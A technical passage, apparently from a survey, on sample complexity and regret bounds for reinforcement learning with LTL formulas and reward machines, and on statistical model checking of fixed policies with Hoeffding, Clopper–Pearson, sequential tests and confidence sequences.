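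G F flag needs two horizons, an outer one (n₁) for "always" and an inner one (n₂) for "eventually". The approximation is true when, for each of the first n₁ steps, the robot visits the flag at that step or later, but no later than step n₂. If the horizons are equal, the approximation can be false even when the formula is satisfied. For example, a robot that visits the flag at every tenth step satisfies G F flag. But with n₁ = n₂ = n, it must be at the flag at step n, so the approximation is true only when n is a multiple of ten. With n₁ = n and n₂ = n², the approximation is true for every n from 4 on.

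Yang's theorem requires n₂/n₁ to tend to infinity. If M is the longest expected wait for the next visit, the inner horizon needed is at most (1 + M)·n₁ on average, so the probability of an error is at most (1 + M)·n₁/n₂. The condition is stronger than necessary, because a single visit between steps n₁ and n₂ meets all the requirements at once. It is enough for n₂ − n₁ to grow without limit, as it does when n₁ = n and n₂ = 2n.

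The set of policies must be fixed in advance. Suppose the robot can wait at the dock, cross to a nearby flag with a 10% risk of slipping each time, or make the earlier jump to the far bank. The jump is best for G F flag, with value 0.5. But a policy that waits until step n, crosses once and then stays at the dock satisfies the approximation with probability 0.9, even though its value for G F flag is 0. Restricting the set to deterministic policies with fixed memory excludes this policy when n is large, because they cannot count to n.

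Yang expects the result to extend to some infinite sets of policies, such as randomised ones with finite memory. The same example shows that the extension needs a further condition. Suppose the horizons are n and n², and a memoryless policy crosses with probability n^(−1.5) at each step. For large n, the policy almost certainly crosses after step n and before step n². It therefore satisfies the approximation with probability close to 0.9, but satisfies G F flag with probability 0.

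### Stopping on a given date

A learner could output arbitrary policies for the first million rounds and still eventually output optimal ones. Convergence in the limit therefore guarantees nothing about the policy a user has at any particular time. Even a policy that has not changed for a long time may still not be optimal, as the 9,000 rounds of crossing show.

Narrow bounds can also be wrong. Suppose the raft lands with probability one in a million per step. At stage 10, the staged method treats the raft as a trap if about 17,000 samples contain no landing, which has a 98% chance of happening. It then gives boarding the value 0, and with enough samples of crossing, both its bounds approach 0.9, although the best value is 1. The guess for p_min is not low enough until stage 20.

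If a user stops the staged method at stage k, the best achievable value lies between the computed bounds with the stated confidence, provided that no possible transition has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ. Training for longer can narrow the bounds and weaken this assumption, but it never removes it. To judge whether the assumption is plausible at stage 10 or stage 20, the user needs information about the brakes, the tiles and the weather from other sources.

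As before, the lower bound does not need the assumption. Each test run in which the final policy reaches the flag is also proof of success. A user can therefore establish that the crossing policy works about 90% of the time, but not that it is optimal. For G ¬water, test runs cannot establish even a success rate, because no finite run proves that the robot will stay dry forever.

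## How large is the regret when rewards or goals depend on history?

Regret is the difference between the best achievable performance and the learner's own, summed over all of training, so it includes losses from poor choices made before the learner becomes optimal. Regret bounds are best developed for reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards on their transitions. For LTL formulas without a time limit, the first algorithm with a regret bound is recent and requires a known p_min, a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

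### Coffee first, then the office

Suppose a robot on a grid of 25 tiles should bring coffee from the kitchen to an office. A reward that depends only on the current tile can't express this task, because the robot should get a reward at the office only if it has been to the kitchen since its last delivery.

A reward machine with two states can reward a robot for visiting the kitchen and then the office. The machine starts in *empty* and moves to *loaded* when the robot reaches the kitchen, which gives no reward. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in *loaded*, the robot receives a reward of 1 and the machine returns to *empty*. Reaching the office while the machine is in *empty* gives no reward. A robot that visits the kitchen, the office, the office again, the kitchen and the office therefore receives rewards of 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1.

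Pairing the 25 tiles with the two machine states gives a product MDP with 50 states. Its reward depends only on the current state and the next one, so any algorithm for ordinary rewards can learn in it. Yang and colleagues showed that with a discount factor, the objective has a PAC guarantee because it is uniformly continuous. With episodes of H steps, applying the best rate for total reward to the product gives |S|·|Q|·|A|·H³/ε² episodes, where |Q| is the number of machine states. For four actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 160 million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

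The factor |Q| is only 2 here, but it grows with the task. If the robot has to make eight deliveries to different offices in a fixed order, the machine needs 16 states, two for each delivery.

### The floor plan is the same at every stage

As with finitary formulas, a standard algorithm on the product wastes samples, because it learns the same floor plan again for every delivery.

Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, remove this waste from R-MAX, the algorithm that omega-PAC also adapts. Their version, QR-Max, keeps one set of counts for the environment and another for the machine. If a state–action pair counts as known after m visits, the number of observations before everything is known falls from |S|·|Q|·|A|·m to

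|S|·|A|·m + |S|·|Q|.

The second term has no factor m because one observation is enough to learn a deterministic machine's response. With m = 1,000, the eight deliveries require 100,400 observations instead of 1.6 million. QR-Max can learn the machine's rules, but it must be given the machine's current state.

On five maps with seven machines each, QR-Max needed ten to a hundred times fewer samples than standard R-MAX and several other algorithms. It also has a PAC guarantee for discounted reward.

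### Regret over one endless run

*Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that never resets and learns to maximize its average reward per step. After T steps, its regret is T times the best long-run average, minus the reward it has collected. If each coffee delivered earns a reward of 1, the best policy delivers one every 20 steps, and the robot has delivered 4,000 in its first 100,000 steps, then its regret is 5,000 − 4,000 = 1,000.

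Without resets, the robot must be able to recover from any mistake, so Bourel and colleagues assume that it can get from every state of the product to every other. The *diameter* D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart, by the quickest route. D is infinite if the robot cannot escape a patch of water, or if the machine has a final state that it never leaves. The results therefore cover repeated deliveries and patrols, but not F flag ∧ G ¬water.

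Their learner knows the machine and keeps a confidence region for the environment's transition probabilities. It plans for the most favourable environment in this region, and plans again whenever the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

D·|S|·√(|A|·T).

UCRL2, a standard algorithm that follows the same principle, has |S|·|Q| in place of |S| when it runs on the product.

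The bound can be smaller still, because D overstates the harm a wrong estimate can do. If the learner misjudges where a step leads, the robot ends up in a different state from the one it planned for, and the loss is at most about the travel time between the two. These states are often close together, because most steps can change the machine's state only slightly. Bourel and colleagues define a *restricted diameter* for each state, which measures only the distances between its possible next states. In one of their examples, the machine's states form a ring and each move along the ring takes about ten steps. With 20 machine states, D is about 101, while the restricted diameters are 10 and 21.

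They also prove that for some environments and machines, every learner has regret of at least order

√(D·|S|·|A|·T).

The machine's size doesn't appear in this expression, but a larger machine raises the lower bound indirectly because the hard examples require D to be more than six times |Q|. A version of the algorithm with tighter confidence regions has regret within a factor of about √(D·K) of the lower bound, where K is the largest number of possible next tiles. With D = 100 and K = 3, this factor is about 17. Bourel and colleagues call their regret near-optimal, which is true of its growth with T, but the optimal dependence on the diameter is still an open question.

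In experiments on patrols of two to four locations, both versions had much lower regret than three standard algorithms on the product.

### Machines that move at random

A warehouse robot may reach the pickup point and find that its item isn't ready. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, model this with a machine whose next state is random. In their example, the item is missing 20% of the time and the delivery point is occupied 10% of the time. The learner knows these probabilities and acts in episodes of H steps. Because it can average over the machine's random moves exactly, it has to explore only to learn the environment. For large T, its regret is of order

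√(H·|S|·|A|·T),

up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for deterministic machines.

For the eight deliveries with H = 20 and T = 2 billion steps, or 100 million episodes, this expression equals 2 million. Lin and Zhang compare it with √(H·|Q|·|S|·|A|·T) for a standard algorithm on the product, which equals 8 million. Dividing by the number of episodes gives an average shortfall of 0.02 per episode instead of 0.08.

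These numbers show how the bounds scale and do not predict the actual regret. The published bound has large constants and a second term that grows only logarithmically with T. In this example, the second term alone is about 5 × 10¹², while the robot can earn at most 2 × 10⁹ in total. The figure for the product comes from a lower bound for arbitrary MDPs with |S|·|Q| states, but Bourel and colleagues point out that the hard MDPs behind such bounds cannot arise as the product of an environment and a reward machine. That bound therefore limits what a general-purpose analysis can guarantee, but a standard algorithm might do better on a real product.

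If the reward machine's probabilities are also unknown, the learner must estimate them along with the environment's. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) note in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* that finding the most favourable combination of the two is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm instead uses a slightly larger confidence region for the product of environment and machine, so it can plan with linear programs. The region's width is the sum of the two estimation errors.

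The table compares the leading terms, without constants or logarithms. S, A and Q are the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states, and E is the largest number of labels to which any one machine state responds. The last column gives the ratio of the product's bound to the specialised bound for the eight deliveries, where E is 1.

| Setting | Specialised algorithm | Standard algorithm on the product | Saving |
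|---|---|---|---|
| Known deterministic machine, no resets | D·S·√(A·T) | D·Q·S·√(A·T) | 16 times |
| Unknown random machine, no resets | D·√((Q²·E + S²·A)·T) | D·Q·S·√(A·T) | 15 times |
| Known random machine, episodes of H steps | √(H·S·A·T) | √(H·Q·S·A·T) | 4 times |

Lin and Zhang also show that a learner can explore before it knows its task. After on the order of |S|⁵·|A|³·H²·G²/ε² episodes, it has enough data to plan for any reward that depends on the H steps of an episode, where G is the maximum total reward per episode. For a finitary formula, G is 1. With three states, two actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 19 million episodes, and the same data work for every formula with that horizon, however large its automaton. That is a lot of data for a single task, but the designer can change the formula without collecting more.

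### When the learner can't see the machine's state

All these results assume the learner can see which state the machine is in. In a *regular decision process*, a finite automaton still summarises everything relevant about the past, but the learner sees neither its state nor its rules. The automaton's state may also affect where the robot goes next. For example, a car may be more likely to skid because it rained earlier.

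Hidden states can make the number of samples needed exponential in the number of automaton states. Suppose a door has two buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses, and a wrong press has no visible effect until the end. The automaton needs only 22 states: one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 20, and one for failure. But there are 2²⁰ possible codes, so a learner that tries them one after another needs about 524,000 attempts on average. If a light showed the automaton's state, the learner would notice each mistake immediately and make at most 20 of them.

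The learner cannot tell "correct so far" from "already failed" until the last press. After one press, a learner that chooses buttons at random has a one in 2¹⁹ chance of making the remaining 19 presses correctly and seeing the difference. A bound therefore cannot be polynomial in the number of hidden states alone. It must also include some measure of how easily the learner can tell those states apart, and this measure may be exponentially small.

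Bourel and colleagues (2024) credit Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo (2021) with the first online algorithm for regular decision processes whose PAC sample count is polynomial in the parameters of the process, but they say its bound is prohibitively large. An earlier algorithm, S3M, has no polynomial bound.

Roberto Cipollone and co-authors later developed RegORL, which learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. Bourel and colleagues describe its sample complexity as near-optimal. The success of such *offline* learning depends heavily on who produced the records. Steier describes a coefficient that measures how well the data cover the states that a good policy would visit. If it is infinite, the learner can't reliably improve its policy without further assumptions. In the door example, records of random presses contain the code about once in a million attempts, but a single record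 from someone who knows the code is enough.

### A regret bound for LTL

For temporal logic, it is natural to count regret in episodes. Let v* be the best achievable satisfaction probability and v_k the satisfaction probability of the policy the learner uses in episode k. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the regret after K episodes as

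R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

They call a learner *regret-free* if R(K)/K tends to zero, and present the first algorithm proven to be regret-free for LTL. As with ε-optimality, regret excludes failures that even the best policy can't avoid.

The core of the algorithm handles reach-avoid tasks, such as reaching the flag without entering the water first. In episode k, the learner does the following:

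1. It computes a confidence region for the transition probabilities from all the data so far.
2. It finds the policy with the highest chance of success in the most favourable model in this region.
3. It sets a deadline long enough that, in this model, the chance of not having reached the goal by then is at most 1/√k. The calculation assumes that the robot returns to the start whenever it enters a bad state.
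4. It follows the policy until it reaches the goal or the deadline passes, resetting after each entry into a bad state.

The proof separates the episodes that reach the goal by the deadline from those that don't. The regret from the first group comes from errors in the model, which shrink as data accumulate. The number of missed deadlines grows only like √K, and each adds at most 1 to the regret. The total regret is of order √K, apart from logarithmic factors.

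For a general LTL formula, the learner first uses p_min to discover the environment's graph. It then reduces the problem, as usual, to reaching an accepting end component of the product, treating the other end components as states to avoid. The resets matter here because the product usually has states from which the robot cannot return, which UCRL2 and similar algorithms don't allow.

The bound depends on p_min through the longest deadline, which Majumdar and colleagues limit to about 3Λ·ln(2√K) steps, with

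Λ = |S|·ln(δ/6)/ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

This grows exponentially with the number of states. For three states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, Λ is about 12,000, and the regret bound falls below the trivial limit of K only after about 240 billion episodes. The learner may replace Λ with the longest deadline it has actually set. If that is 10 steps, the bound falls below K after about 2 million episodes and guarantees an average regret of 0.05 after about 1.2 billion. The published bound for discovering the graph is larger still, at about 5 × 10¹⁸ steps for these three states.

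In practice, the algorithm was much faster than this. On a grid with 17 states and a known graph, its average regret dropped within the first few episodes. On a smaller grid, its average regret fell much faster than omega-PAC's. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the difference to their algorithm updating its policy after every episode, while omega-PAC waits until it has collected enough samples of a state–action pair.

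### An assumption missing from the proof

The limit on the deadlines doesn't hold in every environment. The original robot, for example, can wait at its dock or cross to the flag with a 10% risk of ending in the water. However often it has waited, the confidence region still contains a model in which each wait has a tiny chance of taking it to the flag. In that model, waiting forever is certain to get the robot to the flag.

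With δ = 0.1, the most favourable estimate for crossing falls below 1 after about 7,600 crossings. From then on, the learner waits in every episode. More waiting shrinks the imagined chance but never to zero, so the learner responds only by setting longer deadlines. Its regret then grows by 0.9 per episode, in proportion to K instead of √K.

The proof assumes that reaching the goal takes no longer in the most favourable model than in the true environment. But the learner chooses the model by its probability of success, regardless of how long success takes. The grids in the experiments don't expose this problem, because the robot can reach the target there with probability 1, and no model can have a higher probability of success. The paper also treats end components without a goal state as states to avoid. If this included end components that the robot can leave, the dock would become a forbidden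 state.

The guarantee can therefore be relied on only if the robot can't postpone the outcome forever, a condition Quasar's proof also requires. Merging end components and restricting the confidence region to transitions in the learned graph should remove this particular failure, since the learner already has to know the graph for general formulas.

### Infinitely many bad episodes

A learner can satisfy the √K bound and still make mistakes indefinitely. Suppose it follows an optimal policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it uses a policy that is certain to fail. If v* is 0.9, its regret after a million episodes is 900, because 1,000 of the episode numbers are perfect squares. The average regret is 0.0009 and keeps falling, but the learner never stops having bad episodes. Convergence of values in the limit is a stronger guarantee in this respect. It implies that the average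 of the shortfalls v* − v_k tends to zero, whereas the average can tend to zero even if individual shortfalls keep reaching 0.9.

A bound on the number of bad episodes can rule this out. *Uniform-PAC* learning, which Steier describes for total reward over a fixed horizon, limits the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε for every ε at once. Suppose this number is at most C/ε² for some constant C. The total regret is the area under the curve that shows, for each ε between 0 and 1, how many of the first K episodes have a shortfall above ε. It is therefore at most

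∫₀¹ min(K, C/ε²) dε ≤ 2√(C·K).

So a uniform-PAC guarantee of this form implies √K regret, but the learner that fails on the perfect squares shows that the converse is false.

Omega-PAC's limit on mistakes applies to only one ε, chosen in advance. A learner can meet this limit while keeping a shortfall of 9ε forever, and its regret then grows in proportion to K.

Regret counted per episode also ignores how long episodes last. In M₁ and M₂, where one action leads to the flag and the other into the water, a learner could stay in its first episode until it sees an exit and make no mistakes afterwards. Its regret would be at most 1, even if that episode lasted a billion steps. If every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, a small enough exit probability makes it likely that the first K episodes contain no exit. Since any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up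 to 1, the regret in one of them is then about K/2 or more. Any regret bound that depends only on K and the numbers of states and actions must therefore be at least about K/2, which is why the algorithm needs p_min or similar information.

A designer who has a valid regret bound and wants a single policy is safer picking one of the K policies uniformly at random than taking the last one, which might come from a bad episode. The random policy's expected shortfall is exactly R(K)/K. If this average is at most 0.005, at most 10% of the policies can have a shortfall above 0.05, so a random choice is 0.05-optimal with probability at least 0.9. Under a √K bound, reducing the average from 0.05 to 0.005 takes about a hundred times as many episodes.

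## How many runs does it take to check a fixed policy against a formula?

Testing a policy usually takes far fewer samples than learning it. Fixing the policy leaves no actions to choose, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. (If the policy has memory, the chain's states include that memory.) The designer then tests whether a run of this chain satisfies the formula with at least a required probability, such as 0.9. In statistical model checking, the designer simulates many independent runs, checks the formula on each, and uses the share that satisfy it to estimate that probability with a stated confidence.

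### Counting successes

For a formula with a deadline, such as F≤15 flag, every run ends in success or failure within 15 steps. Let p be the true satisfaction probability and p̂ the share of successes in N runs. Hoeffding's inequality states that

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs. Reducing δ to 0.001 roughly doubles the number, while reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies it by 100.

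Neither the number of states nor any transition probability appears in this formula. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare it to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people are asked and not on the size of the population. The 18,445 runs of 15 steps contain about 277,000 transitions. For the same ε, the earlier bound for learning a finitary objective with a generative model gives about 40 million transitions, ignoring constant factors, even with three states and two actions.

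Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of any bounded quantity, so it requires more runs than necessary when each run simply succeeds or fails. The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) uses the binomial distribution directly. After k successes in N runs, its lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would have probability δ/2, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would.

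*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half the runs succeed, so a designer can calculate in advance how many runs will always be enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives this number as 9,701. The interval's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality is larger for very good and very bad policies. If 990 of 1,000 runs succeed, the Clopper–Pearson interval for p is about 0.982 to 0.995, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.947 to 1.

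Textbook intervals based on the normal distribution are less reliable. If all of 50 runs succeed, the simplest of them has zero width and puts the failure probability at 0. But a policy that fails 1% of the time has a 60% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Budde and colleagues found that such approximations are common among the default methods of current tools. Of the ten tools that let the user request a precision for a probability, only two used a method that provably delivers the stated confidence.

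### Stopping when the answer is clear

A designer who only needs to know whether p is above 0.9 doesn't need a precise estimate of p. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses this to stop early:

1. Choose two values on either side of the threshold, such as 0.89 and 0.91. If p lies between them, either answer is acceptable.
2. Start with a ratio of 1. Multiply it by 0.91/0.89 after each success and by 0.09/0.11 after each failure.
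3. Accept the policy if the ratio reaches 99, and reject it if the ratio falls to 1/99.

The ratio measures how much better 0.91 explains the results than 0.89 does. With these limits, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1%. A test of fixed size based on Hoeffding's inequality would need 23,026 runs for the same error rate, whatever the policy. The sequential test needs approximately the following numbers on average:

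| True success probability | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 207 |
| 0.95 | 415 |
| 0.91 | 2,100 |
| 0.9 | 4,700 |
| 0.8 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 50 |

The test takes longest exactly where the answer matters least.

With physical robots, even a few hundred runs can be expensive. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one team's protocol uses 50 runs per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. If half the runs succeed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about ±0.14 after 50 runs and ±0.07 after 200. The same work gives an example with 20 runs per policy, where two policies' success rates differ by 18 percentage points but there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse policy is better.

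Sequential tests can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one that compares two robot policies by success and failure, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which contain more information per run.

### Three million runs without a failure

Suppose a policy must fail in fewer than one run in a million. If its true failure probability is p, it gets through N runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. N failure-free runs therefore establish, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure probability is at most p if

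(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, N is about 3 million. If each run takes a minute, a single robot needs 5.7 years. At 95% confidence, N is always close to 3/p, so showing that a policy is ten times more reliable takes ten times as many runs.

Solving for p instead gives the upper limit 1 − δ^(1/N), which is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit when there are no failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of limit to evaluate policies from outside vendors, whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. Showing that a policy fails at most 5% of the time at 90% confidence takes only 45 failure-free runs. Even if all 50 hardware runs in the robotics protocol succeeded, the upper limit on the failure probability would be 5.8% at 95% confidence.

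If a simulator can save and restore states, *importance splitting* reduces the number of runs needed. The designer defines intermediate levels on the way to a failure, such as "near the water" and "at the edge", and starts new runs from the states in which earlier runs reached the next level. Suppose there are six levels, and a run at each has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next, or of failing if it is at the last. In the ideal case, where this chance is the same from every state in which a run can enter a level, 10,000 partial runs per level would estimate the failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of about 7%. Plain simulation would need about 185 million full runs for the same accuracy.

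The saving depends on choosing levels that lead towards failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives them automatically for failures that depend on unlikely timing, which earlier automatic methods missed. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) also describes importance sampling, an alternative that changes the model's probabilities to make failures common. The designer then has to correct the estimate for this change. Neither method can be used on a physical robot that can only start from its dock.

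### Why looking repeatedly invalidates an interval

The zero-failure test can reject good policies. A policy that fails once in ten million runs, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million runs. The designer can plan for this by allowing one failure, which raises the required number of runs to about 4.7 million.

Deciding how many failures to allow after the runs have started raises the error rate. Suppose a policy passes if it has no failures in three million runs, and otherwise continues to 4.7 million runs and passes if it has failed only once. A policy whose failure probability is exactly one in a million passes at the first point with probability 5% and at the second with a further 2.6%, so the error rate is 7.6%. Adding a third attempt, which allows two failures in 6.3 million runs, raises it to 9.4%.

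This problem affects every standard interval that a designer recomputes as data arrive. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard intervals recomputed forever will, with probability 1, exclude the true value at some point. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the largest random swings of the average shrink more slowly, in proportion to √(ln ln N)/√N. A designer who stops when the interval looks favourable may stop during one of these swings.

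Budde and colleagues tested a common procedure that recomputes a normal confidence interval after every run and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. They used it to estimate expected rewards on 44 benchmark instances. The nominal confidence level was 95%, but on the worst instance the interval contained the true value only 72% of the time.

A simple remedy is to divide δ among the inspections. If inspection i gets 6δ/(π²i²), the shares add up to δ, so all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the tenth inspection then needs 2.4 times as many runs as a single planned inspection to get a Hoeffding interval of the same width. Shrinking the shares too quickly is worse, because Kueffner and colleagues show that if they fall exponentially at evenly spaced inspections, the interval's width does not approach zero. With an inspection every 1,000 runs and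 each share half the previous one, a Hoeffding interval never gets narrower than about ±0.019.

### Intervals that stay valid

A *confidence sequence* is a sequence of intervals, one after each run, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true value. The designer can check the interval after every run and stop at any time, for any reason, without losing this guarantee.

One construction uses imaginary bets. For each possible failure probability q, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against q. Before each run, the gambler predicts the chance of failure from the earlier runs alone. After the run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

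(predicted probability of what happened)/(probability of what happened according to q).

If q is the true value, these bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence therefore contains every q for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. Wald's test also multiplies ratios, but it compares two values chosen in advance, while this gambler's predictions adapt to the data.

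Being able to stop at any time requires extra runs, and how many depends on the predictions. Kueffner and colleagues test a version that initially treats all probabilities as equally likely. After N failure-free runs, its wealth against q is 1/((N + 1)(1 − q)ᴺ). Ruling out a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ then takes about 20 million failure-free runs, compared with 3 million for a single planned inspection. Betting half the money on the policy never failing, and the other half as before, reduces the 20 million to about 3.7 million. If a failure occurs, the first half is lost, but the sequence remains valid. The designer has to choose the betting scheme before seeing the data.

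Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. However, they measured this on a different task, finding the *best* achievable reachability probability in an MDP with a known graph but unknown transition probabilities. They compared 20 methods and scored each by how many times more samples it needed than the best method on the same model. Their best method scored 1.3, and a corrected and improved version of the algorithm by Ashok and colleagues scored 50.

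Confidence sequences account for only part of this difference. A more conventional method that divides δ among inspections and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals scored 5.9. The new tool also updates its value estimates while it samples, which helps it choose where to sample next. A designer checking a fixed policy has no such choice to make, and so should not expect a fiftyfold saving. The main benefit is being able to stop early without losing the guarantee.

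They also argue that the correctness proofs of most earlier algorithms for this task, including omega-PAC, are invalid because the algorithms reuse the whole of δ at each inspection. But this objection doesn't seem to apply to omega-PAC, because it estimates each state–action pair only once, from the first k samples.

### More answers from the same runs

A designer may want to know how the success probability depends on the deadline. Testing F≤n flag separately for every n would require dividing δ among the deadlines. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, avoid this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an entire distribution at once:

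Pr(the estimated distribution is off by more than ε anywhere) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality. If the designer records when each run first reaches the flag, 18,445 runs are therefore enough to estimate the success probability for every deadline up to the length of the runs, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are within 0.01 of the true values.

The same band gives intervals for quantiles, such as the time within which 30% of runs finish, and for the average over the worst outcomes. On a model with 17 billion states, 100 runs were enough to place the 0.3-quantile of the number of draws between 9 and 11, and 1,000 runs narrowed this to between 10 and 11.

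### When can a run without a deadline stop?

All these counts assume that each run ends with a clear result. If the formula has no deadline, a run may not have one at any finite step. For example, a robot that keeps moving between its dock and a yard may still reach the flag later.

Under a policy with finite memory, the result is clear once the designer knows that the run has entered its final set, the states that it will keep visiting forever. Daca and colleagues test for this during each run, using only a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min:

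1. Draw the graph of the transitions seen so far in the run. If the run is now in a set of states that it can go round and has not left, treat this set as a candidate.
2. From then on, count the visits to each state in the set. If the run leaves the set or discovers a new state, discard the candidate.
3. If every state has at least k visits, stop the run and declare the candidate final.

If the candidate is not final, the run must have missed an exit k times, which happens with probability at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. With p_min = 0.01 and k = 500, this bound is 0.7%.

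Because a run may go through many false candidates, the i-th candidate gets only δ/2ⁱ of the permitted error. The required number of visits is

k_i = (i + log₂(1/δ))/log₂(1/(1 − p_min)).

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first candidate needs 757 visits to each state, and each later candidate needs about 69 more than the one before. The total chance of stopping a run wrongly is at most δ, even though the number of candidates isn't known in advance.

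For F flag, a wrong stop can only turn a success into an apparent failure, so the measured success probability is too low by at most δ. For other LTL formulas, Daca and colleagues run the chain together with a deterministic Rabin automaton and check whether the final set is accepting. A wrong stop can then make the measured probability too high or too low, again by at most δ. They apply Wald's test to the results and narrow the range between the test's two values to allow for this error.

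Perez and colleagues sketch an alternative for a designer who knows the recurrence time instead of p_min. It stops every run after that many steps.

### Huge models and small traps

Daca and colleagues tested their method on standard verification models, with a tolerance of 0.01 on either side of the threshold, error rates of 1% and a 15-minute time limit. The table compares their method with PRISM's numerical algorithm, which works from the full model.

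| Model | States | Objective | Sampling | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eql(20,20) | 1.7 quadrillion | Reachability | 31 s | Timed out |
| nand(70,5) | 67 million | Reachability | 7 s | Timed out |
| bluetooth(10) | More than 569,000 | LTL | 8 s | Timed out |
| Chain with long detours | 39 | Reachability | Timed out | 2 s |
| herman(21) | 10 billion | LTL | Timed out | 2 s |

On the largest model, the method needed 1,071 runs of about 1,400 steps each. On the chain with 39 states, runs averaged more than 500,000 steps. The time therefore depends much less on the total number of states than on how long runs take to reach a final set and how large that set is.

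Checking reachability can be fast even when final sets are large, because a run can stop as soon as it reaches the target. A grid model with final sets of up to 250,000 states took 6 seconds, since runs rarely entered a final set without a target. For an LTL formula that requires recurrence, the method has to explore the final set fully, and it timed out on a smaller version of the same grid.

Daca and colleagues also ran an older method that ends each run with a fixed small probability at every step. When this probability was set to 0.001, the method gave a wrong answer on a chain of 41 states. The user has to set the probability low enough for the chain, which again requires outside information.

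### What a passed check leaves open

A policy can pass a check and still be far from optimal. The crossing policy passes a requirement of 0.85 even if a slow raft would always get across. Ruling out a better policy requires solving the harder problem that Ashok and colleagues address.

Checking many policies and keeping one that passes also weakens the guarantee. If a learner produces 1,000 policies and none meets the requirement, checking each at 95% confidence may still pass up to 50 of them on average. Dividing δ by 1,000 corrects this and raises the Hoeffding count from 18,445 to 52,984 runs per policy. Alternatively, the designer can select a policy first and then check it with fresh runs.

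The result also depends on what counts as a failure. GS and colleagues point out that a policy can avoid safety violations by ending its episodes early, so they count a run as a failure if it violates the safety limit or misses its goal. In LTL terms, they check F flag ∧ G ¬water instead of G ¬water alone.

Finally, the runs must come from the environment where the robot will work. If the chance of slipping rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the crossing policy's success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, however many runs it passed before. GS and colleagues therefore repeat their tests with different amounts of noise in the policy's observations and actions, and map the conditions under which it remains reliable. Certifying a 5% failure limit at 90% confidence takes 45 failure-free runs in one setting. Certifying all 100 settings of a ten-by-ten grid with 90% joint confidence takes 135 failure-free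 runs per setting. The certificates still cover only the kinds of change the designer tested.

If the formula has a deadline of H steps, and the probability of any set of next states differs by at most η between the test environment and the real one, then the policy's success probability differs by at most H·η. There is no such limit without a deadline. With η = 0.0001 and H = 100, a policy that succeeds at least 95% of the time in the test environment succeeds at least 94% of the time in the real one.

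## What can be guaranteed for "never do this"?

A safety formula such as G ¬water, which forbids something for the whole run, has no PAC guarantee, as the two-environment proof showed. A second difficulty is that the sample that reveals a danger may itself be the accident the formula forbids. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell them apart, and it can't undo the wrong choice. The designer can assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge of the dangers, or let it ask for help.

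### How small risks accumulate

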